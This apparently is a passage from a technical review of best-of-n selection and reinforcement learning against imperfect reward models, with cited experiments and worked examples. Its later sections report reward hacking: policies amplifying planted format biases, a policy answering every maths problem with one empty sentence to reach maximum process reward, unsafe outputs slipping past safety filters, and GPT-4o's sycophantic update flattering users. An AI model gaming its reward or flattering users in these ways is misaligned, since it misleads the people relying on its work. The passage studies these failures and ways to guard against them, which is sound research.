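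Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion for problems with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have Gaussian scores, the correct answers have the higher mean, and the wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

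n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

For the last row of the table, this is about 7. If the standard deviation for bad responses were 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be about 3,000. A modest change in the spread of the reward model's scores for bad responses can therefore determine whether the failure appears at a small n or at one nobody would reach. The formula is a leading-order approximation, so it doesn't give the exact n at which accuracy peaks.

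Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 candidates. With quality spread evenly between its two limits, Gaussian errors never made quality decline. Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom did so at every level of correlation between score and quality. A more accurate reward model made the decline later and smaller. With the heaviest tail they tried, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later loss by about 40 per cent. In one simulation where the errors varied most among bad responses, quality declined even though ranking accuracy was 82.8 per cent.

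### How often real reward models fail this way

To find out how common the simulated problem is in practice, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset from 2024 with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. Its five tasks cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following, and short Python programs from a benchmark called MBPP+. A program can check whether a response to any of these tasks is correct. The researchers paired each task with each of 13 reward models, for a total of 65 pairings.

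In 59 of the 65 pairings, the four highest-scoring of the 32 responses to a prompt were correct more often than the average response. In the other six, all on MBPP+, the top four were correct less often.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy on MBPP+ | Best n | Correctness lost from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 0.043 |
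| InternLM2, 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 0.076 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 0.171 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B met the researchers' strict criterion for a rise followed by a decline. Its accuracy was highest at n = 2 and had fallen by 0.059 by n = 32 (95 per cent interval 0.018 to 0.100). For Nemotron, Starling and the larger InternLM2 model, any selection was harmful. The evidence for the remaining two models is weaker because their gains from a smaller n were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

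An ordinary accuracy check could have revealed these failures, unlike the flaw in the worked example. All six reward models ranked pairs on MBPP+ at close to chance or worse. Across the 65 pairings, ranking accuracy was about as good as the measure based on the top four responses at predicting where a smaller n would help. It is mathematically possible for a reward model to have good overall accuracy and a bad upper tail. Gui and colleagues produced one in simulation but did not find a clear case among these pairings.

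The wrong programs near the top of the ranking were generally polished. They were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and somewhat more likely to parse, define the requested function and include a description of it. They also more often had prose around the code. This looks more like a consistent preference for tidy presentation than a reaction to incidental wording, but the comparison is only descriptive and does not establish that these features caused the high scores.

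The same reward model can also have a good upper tail for one policy and a bad one for another. On MBPP+, the four responses that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct more often than average (by 0.130) when they came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but less often than average (by 0.127) when they came from Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models with bad tails for some policies also had good tails for others. A developer who changes the policy therefore can't assume that a previously safe n is still safe.

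In most pairings, best-of-n performance did not decline within the tested range. But that range ended at n = 32, which is small because a flaw confined to the top-scoring 1 per cent of responses would decide only about a quarter of the selections. The reward models and policies also date from 2024 or earlier. Every task had answers that a program could check, so the results may not carry over to the open-ended requests for which developers now mostly use learned reward models.

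Declines appeared more readily in other experiments. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on preferences generated by a gold reward model, then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, gold reward rose and then fell, and this pattern was more pronounced when they used little training data or randomly flipped a quarter of its labels. In other runs it fell from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed flat before rising again at large n. Reward models this small and noisily trained are an unusually harsh test. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased.

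### Changing only the input format

Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems. They tested four reward models and found no clear decline with any of them on either set, up to n = 256, when the models were given both the question and the answer.

The researchers then changed the input to the reward models but kept the answers the same. In the answer-only format, they removed the question and presented the answer as a user message. For one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, this moved peak accuracy on MATH-500 from n = 64 to n = 4. Accuracy then fell by 0.060 between n = 4 and n = 256, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.032 to 0.088. The accuracy of the top-scoring 1 per cent of answers went from 0.054 above average to 0.031 below it.

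Two further tests suggest that the missing question isn't the whole explanation, although a reward model can hardly judge an answer without knowing what was asked. Both tests used the usual layout of a user's message followed by an assistant's reply.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Loss by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.005 (not significant) |
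| Answer only, as a user's message | 58.1% | 4 | 0.060 |
| A placeholder in place of the question | 69.8% | 96 | 0.008 (not significant) |
| Another problem's question | 61.3% | 16 | 0.010 (not significant) |

With the placeholder, Tulu-3 8B still had no question, but the clear decline disappeared. Gui and colleagues therefore caution against attributing the failure to the missing question alone and call the change of role and layout an important confound. The answer-only format also caused no clear decline in the three other reward models, or in Tulu-3 8B on GSM8K.

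This experiment comes closest to showing that brittleness itself can affect best-of-n. The answer-only and placeholder formats both withhold the question and differ mainly in how they present the answer, which should not affect whether it is correct. But an answer presented as a user's message is also very unlike a reward model's training data, so poor extrapolation describes the fault equally well. A developer can avoid this failure by always giving the reward model the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply.

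## Choosing n and a safer selection rule

The simplest protection against a reward model whose highest scores are unreliable is a smaller n, which also takes less compute. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 analysis of reward hacking, explains that best-of-n can return only what the reference policy writes, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the policy produces one and on the number of draws. If one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates, that phrase will seldom appear among 16 candidates but will usually appear among 1,000.

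A developer can't use the reward model's own scores to decide how small n should be, because the scores keep rising as n grows, even after quality has begun to fall. The developer can instead measure quality on a sample of prompts, or switch to a selection rule that gives extreme scores less influence.

### Capping n on labelled prompts

To choose a cap, a developer generates K responses to each of a set of prompts, scores them with the reward model, and has people or a program judge their quality. This pool is enough to calculate the expected quality at every n up to K. Rank the K responses from the lowest score to the highest. If we draw n of them at random, the response at rank j wins with probability

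(j − 1 choose n − 1) / (K choose n)

Suppose a prompt has five responses that, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, wrong, correct, correct and wrong. The chance that best-of-n returns a correct response is 0.4 at n = 1, 0.5 at n = 2, 0.4 at n = 3, 0.2 at n = 4 and zero at n = 5. The developer averages these chances over all the prompts at each n and chooses the n with the highest average.

The peak of a noisy curve tends to look better than it is, so the developer should choose the cap on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Gui and colleagues did this for their 65 pairs of task and reward model. If the four highest-scoring of the 32 responses were worse than average on the first half, they capped n at the value that did best there. Otherwise they left n at 32. They measured the result on the second half, then did it again with the halves swapped.

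Across all 65 pairings, the cap raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.0085 over best-of-32 (95 per cent interval 0.0019 to 0.0168). Nearly all of that gain came from the six pairings with a bad upper tail, where the average increase was 0.092 (6 × 0.092 / 65 ≈ 0.0085). Developers whose reward model has a good upper tail should therefore expect no gain in quality from this kind of cap.

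Small gains are also hard to confirm. If the answers selected with two values of n differ in correctness on 20 per cent of 500 test prompts, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. That sample is large enough to detect a loss of 6 points, but confirming a gain of 1 point would take several thousand prompts.

A cap on n gives no information about values of n above K, and a new policy requires new labels. The cap is also the same for every prompt, so it loses some of the benefit of sampling on prompts where the reward model is accurate.

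### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n generates the same n candidates as ordinary best-of-n but returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to

e^(λ · r(x, y))

At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Some papers write the weight as exp(β × score), but here β remains the penalty coefficient from RLHF, so a larger β gives the score less influence. Soft best-of-n needs no training, and when n is large it approximates the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective with β = 1/λ.

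Suppose candidates A, B and C score 5, 4.5 and 2. The table shows two possibilities for their true quality. In the first, A is overrated and the qualities are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. In the second, A is the best and the qualities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

| λ | Chance of returning A, B, C | Expected quality if A is overrated | Expected quality if A is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
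| 1 | 60%, 37%, 3% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 88%, 12%, 0% | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary best-of-n | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Soft selection helps in one case and hurts in the other even though the scores are identical, so choosing λ well requires other evidence about how far to trust the top score.

Gui and colleagues compared their cap with a version of soft best-of-n that uses ranks instead of raw scores. The soft version gained 0.092 on the six pairings with a bad tail, about the same as the cap, but only 0.0068 over all 65. So it must have lost an average of about 0.002 on the other 59, where softening the choice mostly discarded useful information. The overall difference between the two methods was not significant.

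Tests on robots also found modest gains. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model proposed 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a physics simulator predicted each one's outcome and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator. They ran 60 simulated tasks ten times for each setting. The table compares best-of-75 with a favourable λ for each error.

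| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft selection | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of runs safely. The larger gains are about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent, so chance could explain them. The researchers also chose λ using the same runs they report, and the best value differed for each error (16, 8 and 2). The scorer was a simulator with artificial faults, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned reward models.

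### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses labelled data to set λ, or n in ordinary best-of-n. It first replaces each score with its percentile among the reference policy's responses. It then calculates how expected quality changes as the setting increases and looks for the value where the change is zero.

For soft best-of-n, that change equals the covariance between true quality and score percentile among the responses that the rule currently returns. If the higher-scoring ones among them are still better on average, a larger λ will improve the result. When the covariance reaches zero, a further increase no longer helps. For ordinary best-of-n, with Q(u) the average quality at position u in the ranking, the condition is

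∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the previous section's example of a flaw in the top 1 per cent, the solution is n = 5.4, which rounds to the correct peak at n = 5.

HedgeTune relies on quality having at most one peak, which is not always the case. With several peaks, the algorithm may stop at a low one, or even at the bottom of a dip. Calculating the whole curve from the labelled pool avoids this and takes little compute. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the labels could come from a language-model judge or a reward model that needs too much compute for routine use. If the judge shares the reward model's biases, though, the chosen setting will be too aggressive.

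Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, makes the number of samples random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and returns the highest-scoring one. It therefore generates μ + 1 responses on average. When scores are expressed as percentiles, the resulting policy's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average score. A developer can therefore approximate the result of RLHF at any penalty strength by changing only μ.

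The trade-off concerns the proxy score, so Best-of-Poisson offers no special protection against scoring errors. In the same example, its expected quality peaks at 0.743 with an average of 6.4 samples, slightly below best-of-5's 0.753. Soft selection by percentile from a very large pool reaches 0.741 at best. All three rules sometimes pick from the flawed top 1 per cent, even at these settings.

In the first of two tests, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and defined true quality to match the proxy score except at the top, where it fell as the score rose. With the top 5 per cent misaligned in this way, tuned soft selection achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. This setup is close to ideal for the method, because the researchers built in the fault it corrects.

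They also tested tuned soft selection with the small, 44-million-parameter reward models described earlier. It kept true reward near its peak at values of n where ordinary best-of-n had declined. When the reward model was harmful from the start, the best λ was zero, which means picking a candidate at random. Tuning therefore mainly protected against choosing too large an n.

### Inference-time pessimism

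Soft best-of-n can still heavily favour a rare response, because a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a rule whose weights grow only linearly. It replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The squared term heavily penalises making a few responses many times more likely than they are under the reference policy.

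The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by

max(0, (r(x, y) − c) / β)

where the cut-off c makes the multipliers average 1. The algorithm estimates c from n samples. It then goes through a set of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first that it accepts. For the three candidates scoring 5, 4.5 and 2, β = 0.5 gives c = 4 and multipliers of 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm returns A two-thirds of the time, B one-third and C never.

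The linear weights matter most for rare exploits. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, no response can become more than 21 times as probable as under the reference policy. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 responses could therefore make up at most 2.1 per cent of the output, however large n is. Best-of-1,000 would return it 63 per cent of the time if it outscored every other response. With the same β, the exponential rule can multiply a response's probability by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

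The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how readily the reference policy π₀ already produces good responses. The coverage coefficient, C, is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses from a good comparison policy π. If π chooses evenly among the best 1 per cent of the reference policy's responses, each is 100 times as probable under π as under π₀, so C is 100. A lower C means that good responses are easier to find. If the reference policy never produces a good response, C is infinite and no way of selecting among its samples can help.

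Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples and R the maximum reward. Up to constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the good policy is at most

best-of-n: R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n

pessimism: ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The best-of-n bound holds once n is large enough compared with C, and its second term then grows without limit as n increases. The bound for pessimism holds once n is at least roughly R/β and doesn't depend on n beyond that. With the best β, the pessimism bound is proportional to ε, while the best-of-n bound at its best n is proportional to ε^(2/3). Ignoring logarithms, an eightfold reduction in the reward model's error would therefore shrink the pessimism bound eightfold and the best-of-n bound only fourfold. No selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below about ε√C in the worst case.

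The guarantee only keeps quality from falling below a certain level. Quality that starts above that level can still fall as n grows. And the best β depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the rules with a budget of 8,192 responses. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference policy, Phi-3-Mini, listing pessimism first and best-of-n second. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice problems in mathematics and chemistry.

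| Task | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and lost by less than 1 point in the rest, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best β in each case but didn't tune n. The clearest difference was with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where pessimism undid the harm from best-of-n but was not significantly better than a single response. Huang and colleagues suspect that answers marked right or wrong are an easy case for best-of-n, and that finer measures of quality would show larger differences between the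 methods.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

This form of pessimism limits how far the whole output distribution moves. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this limit is too conservative because it holds back unusual responses even when the reward model scores them correctly. Its method, "caution", lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar.

The method trains a small network, without labels, to predict the reward model's internal activity at one layer on ordinary responses from the policy. The network should predict poorly on unusual responses, so the selection rule subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each response's reward. The extra computation is of the same order as scoring the response.

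The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, so MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, also tested whether the predictor would transfer. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
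| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5% | 11.5 → 8.5% | 17.3 → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1% | 12.3 → 10.1% | 18.5 → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3% | 13.6 → 11.9% | 22.9 → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response. This is good evidence that the OASST model was misleading on those problems, but it also suggests that the penalty was replacing the reward model there rather than correcting it.

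In a separate run on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2 per cent with no penalty to 81.0 per cent when the penalty had 80 per cent of the weight. A more accurate predictor didn't help, because it also predicted unusual responses well, so its errors no longer set those responses apart.

One published example suggests that part of the gain comes from demoting answers that a simple format check could also catch. The reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also left out the marker that the prompt required before the final number, so a check for that marker might have rejected it with almost no computation.

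All of these tasks have fixed answers, and familiar-looking solutions may well be correct more often. In creative writing or research, an unusual response may be the best one, and the caution penalty would tend to discard it. The penalty may also miss brittleness in its narrow sense, because a response can still look entirely familiar when an ordinary synonym raises its score.

### Adapting to the shape of the scores

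Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose choosing between aggressive and cautious selection separately for each prompt. Their method needs no labels. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimates how densely the responses crowd towards the top, using the model

P(gap from the top score ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

When κ is 0.25, only one response in 10,000 scores within 0.1 of the maximum, compared with 56 per cent when κ is 4. Hsu and colleagues call the second case heavy-tailed, but the previous section used that term for rare, enormous errors.

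The method weights candidates almost exponentially when κ is small, as soft best-of-n does, and moves towards the linear weights of pessimism when κ is large. In between, it uses the Tsallis divergence, a family that includes versions of the KL and χ² divergences. The reasoning is that high scorers are too rare for a cautious rule to find when κ is small, while aggressive weighting when κ is large makes the selected responses depend too heavily on errors in the top scores. Hsu and colleagues report that the method outperforms fixed rules on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference.

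The distribution of scores doesn't determine which responses are good. If the best and worst candidates swapped true qualities, every score would stay the same, and so would κ. Gui and colleagues found a related problem when they tested whether the spread of the top scores could predict where a cap on n would help. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 for the spread and 0.97 for ranking accuracy, which requires labels. They didn't test Best-of-Tails itself, because their public data lacked the information needed to rescale the scores.

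### Selection behind a safety filter

Many systems first remove candidates that a learned safety model rejects and then return the highest-scoring of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how a larger n can make this combination less safe. The filter lets a few unsafe responses through, and if the reward model scores them highly, a larger n gives best-of-n more chances to select one.

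Suppose 1 per cent of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. The chance of returning an unsafe response is 63 per cent at n = 100 and 99 per cent at n = 500. The filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. Wachi and colleagues prove that both models' average errors can be arbitrarily small while some n still makes an unsafe choice almost certain. In their experiments with language models, unsafe choices rose with n mainly because unsafe candidates more often outranked all the safe ones.

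They also apply linear weighting to the responses that pass the filter. If 1 per cent of those are unsafe and scores range from 0 to 1, their upper bound on the chance of choosing an unsafe response is 15 per cent at β = 0.5 and 45 per cent at β = 0.05, for any n. The real figures may be much lower. But no weighting rule can remove unsafe responses that have passed the filter. If the reward model ranks those responses low, ordinary best-of-n may be safer than the regularised rule, which sometimes picks lower-ranked candidates.

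Khattar and colleagues saw the same pattern in their robot tests. They allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe and chose the one with the best progress score. When object positions were noisy, they still chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Refitting the relative weights on safety and progress helped in one group of tasks, but made both safety and completion worse overall when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

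### Matching the rule to the situation

Soft best-of-n, pessimism and caution can all run without labels, but each has a strength setting that the researchers judged by true quality. A developer without labels has to guess the setting, so even a few hundred judged prompts are likely to help more than a more elaborate rule. In the table, a small n means up to about 16.

| Situation | Rule to try first | What can still go wrong |
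|---|---|---|
| Labels, small n | Calculate quality at every n and cap it at the peak | The best n may be 1, as with some reward models on code |
| Labels, large n | Compare a cap with tuned soft selection or pessimism on held-out prompts | A rare flaw may appear only beyond the largest n tested |
| A trusted but expensive judge, no human labels | Let the judge label a sample, then proceed as with labels | The judge may share the reward model's biases |
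| No labels, small n | Ordinary best-of-n, with people reading some of the winners | A reward model that ranks the task badly does harm even at n = 2 |
| No labels, large n, answers in a standard form | Reduce n, or add a penalty for unfamiliar responses | The penalty may reject a correct answer in an unusual form |
| No labels, large n, open-ended writing | Reduce n, or use pessimism with a large β | Cautious selection gives up some of the best responses |
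| A safety filter before selection | Keep n small, improve the filter and check the winners again | Unsafe responses that pass both checks |

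## How reinforcement learning exploits scoring errors

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy, so users see a phrase that the reward model overrates only when the policy happens to generate it. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often, so the phrase becomes more common, even in responses sampled without best-of-n selection.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds an undeserved 0.5 points to its score. Best-of-16 returns a response with the phrase at most 1.6 per cent of the time, because only 1.6 per cent of 16-candidate sets contain one. If the responses are otherwise alike, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(0.5/β). The phrase then appears in 13 per cent of responses when β is 0.1 and in 96 per cent when β is 0.05.

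Training also moves the policy into text that the reward model has not seen. A developer who uses best-of-n can label a sample of responses once, and the results stay valid because every candidate comes from the same reference policy. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the responses, so measurements from the start of training go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers, the programs and models that mark answers right or wrong. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as stronger models wrote the answers. That experiment involved no training, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens during a training run.

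### One update, step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular alternative to PPO, and its updates are simple enough to follow by hand. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the words in responses with a positive advantage more probable and the words in those with a negative advantage less probable.

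Suppose a reward model gives four responses, A to D, scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. C is vague and scores below the average of 4.5, so the update makes it less likely. Now suppose C makes the same vague points in a bulleted list, and the reward model adds 2 points for lists.

| Response | Score with C as prose | Advantage | Score with C as a list | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +1.5 | 6 | +1.0 |
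| B | 5 | +0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −0.5 | 6 | +1.0 |
| D | 3 | −1.5 | 3 | −2.0 |

The format change turns C's advantage from negative to positive, so the update now makes C more likely. B is a better answer and its score is unchanged, but the update no longer makes it more likely. In a group of G responses, an undeserved bonus of k raises the advantage of the response that gets it by k(1 − 1/G) and lowers the advantage of each of the others by k/G.

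The algorithm has no information about why response C scored well, so it raises the probability of C's claims, tone and bullets together. Over many prompts, the claims differ but the bullets recur, so the small increases in the probability of lists add up. Because the same weights produce every response, lists can also become more common on prompts that were not used in training.

Once every response in a group is a list, the bonus raises the group's average by the full 2 points, so it cancels out. The push towards lists then stops, but only the KL penalty pushes the policy back towards prose.

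GRPO normally also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 produce the same advantages as scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of incidental wording, training still pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring wording as strongly as it would if the responses differed in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that this step treats all scores as equally reliable and can push the policy to imitate the responses the reward model is least sure about. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

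### A planted format bias

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately added a small flaw to training data to see how it reaches the policy. They removed the preference pairs that contained bold text or lists from a dataset, then added at most a few hundred pairs whose responses differed only in format, with the formatted one marked as better. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested each on 200 pairs that also differed only in format.

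Without any planted pairs, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5 per cent of the time and the list version 51 per cent. When planted pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure for bold rose to 88 per cent and, in a separate reward model, the figure for lists rose to 77.5 per cent. With only 0.14 per cent planted pairs, the figure for lists was 71.5 per cent.

Reward models can also learn such preferences even when nobody plants them. ArmoRM, a released reward model, scored the bold version higher in 98 per cent of the pairs.

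Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases for selection and for training. In best-of-n with Llama-3-8B-it, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 256 raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

For training, they started from a different model that hardly ever used bold. They compared PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The reward model formed each pair by choosing the best and worst of five responses. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses in advance. In iterative DPO, the updated policy wrote new ones for each of three rounds.

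| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The difference between offline and iterative DPO is consistent with the policy having to write a format before training can reinforce it. The starting model uses bold text in only 0.37 per cent of responses, so a set of five rarely contains any. Iterative DPO and PPO sample from the updated policy, so each increase in bold text provides more examples to reinforce. Best-of-n would need at least 70 samples per prompt from the starting model to return bold text as often as the PPO policy writes it, even if a bold response always scored highest when there was one.

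The reward model in these training runs had 0.7 per cent planted data for bold and 1.4 per cent for lists, more than the headline figure of under 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO against reward models with only 0.35 per cent for bold or 0.7 per cent for lists. They report that the online methods amplified the biases throughout training.

More seriously, the researchers did no online run with a reward model that lacked the planted bias, for comparison. In earlier work, two of them and other colleagues had trained a policy from the same starting model without planting a bias, and it used bold in 41.5 per cent of its responses. The planted pairs therefore may not explain all of the increase in bold.

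It is also unclear whether the responses got worse. The AlpacaEval win rates rose, but GPT-4 judges the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5 per cent of the format pairs. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by about 3 points after PPO but rose after both kinds of DPO. The experiment shows that training can amplify a consistent bias, which may or may not make the content worse.

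*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives more direct evidence of lower quality. Ordinary PPO kept raising the proxy reward of Gemma2-2B after about 10,000 steps while its win rate gradually fell. With Gemma2-9B, the problem began after about 1,500 steps, and the win rate eventually fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually and showed no clear failure. The choice of policy model can therefore matter as much as the choice of reward model.

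### Training against process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) first tested two process reward models, which score a solution step by step. It used edits like those in the brittleness tests described earlier. The table gives the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
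| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly gave stable scores under rephrasing, but they often missed edits that should have changed the score. Their weaknesses differed, though the results are somewhat inconsistent. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model reliably penalises an unrelated question and the Qwen model mostly doesn't, but the averages suggest the opposite.

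The researchers then used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The process reward model provided the only reward. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

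The result comes from how this reward model's scores are combined. The model is meant to identify the first wrong step, so a solution's reward is the score of its worst step. A sentence with no mathematics contains no wrong step, so it avoids the low score that any real attempt at a hard problem might receive.

With the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased some of these solutions to the AIME 2025 problems to measure how much of the reward gain depended on wording.

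| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43 per cent. The other 57 per cent probably didn't reflect better mathematics either, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from scoring errors that a paraphrase test would miss.

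This result may not show that training can find wording to which a seemingly stable reward model is sensitive, because the stability test and the training run used different models. The test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the training run used the smaller one, which may have been more sensitive from the start. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as well would have helped to settle this.

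The training set, AIME 2024, was also too hard for a policy this small. It has only 30 problems, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points, and the policy could solve almost none of them. This made gaming the reward much easier than solving the problems. A stronger policy trained on easier problems might have learned some mathematics before it began gaming the reward.

A reward model's resistance to one kind of attack did not predict its resistance to exploitation during training. In a separate test, the researchers searched for 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 with the small Skywork model, but failed with the Qwen model. In training, however, the Qwen model's reward reached its maximum sooner than the Skywork model's, and the policy needed only one ordinary sentence to exploit it.

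### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in its reinforcement learning, and their relative weights affect what the policy learns. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

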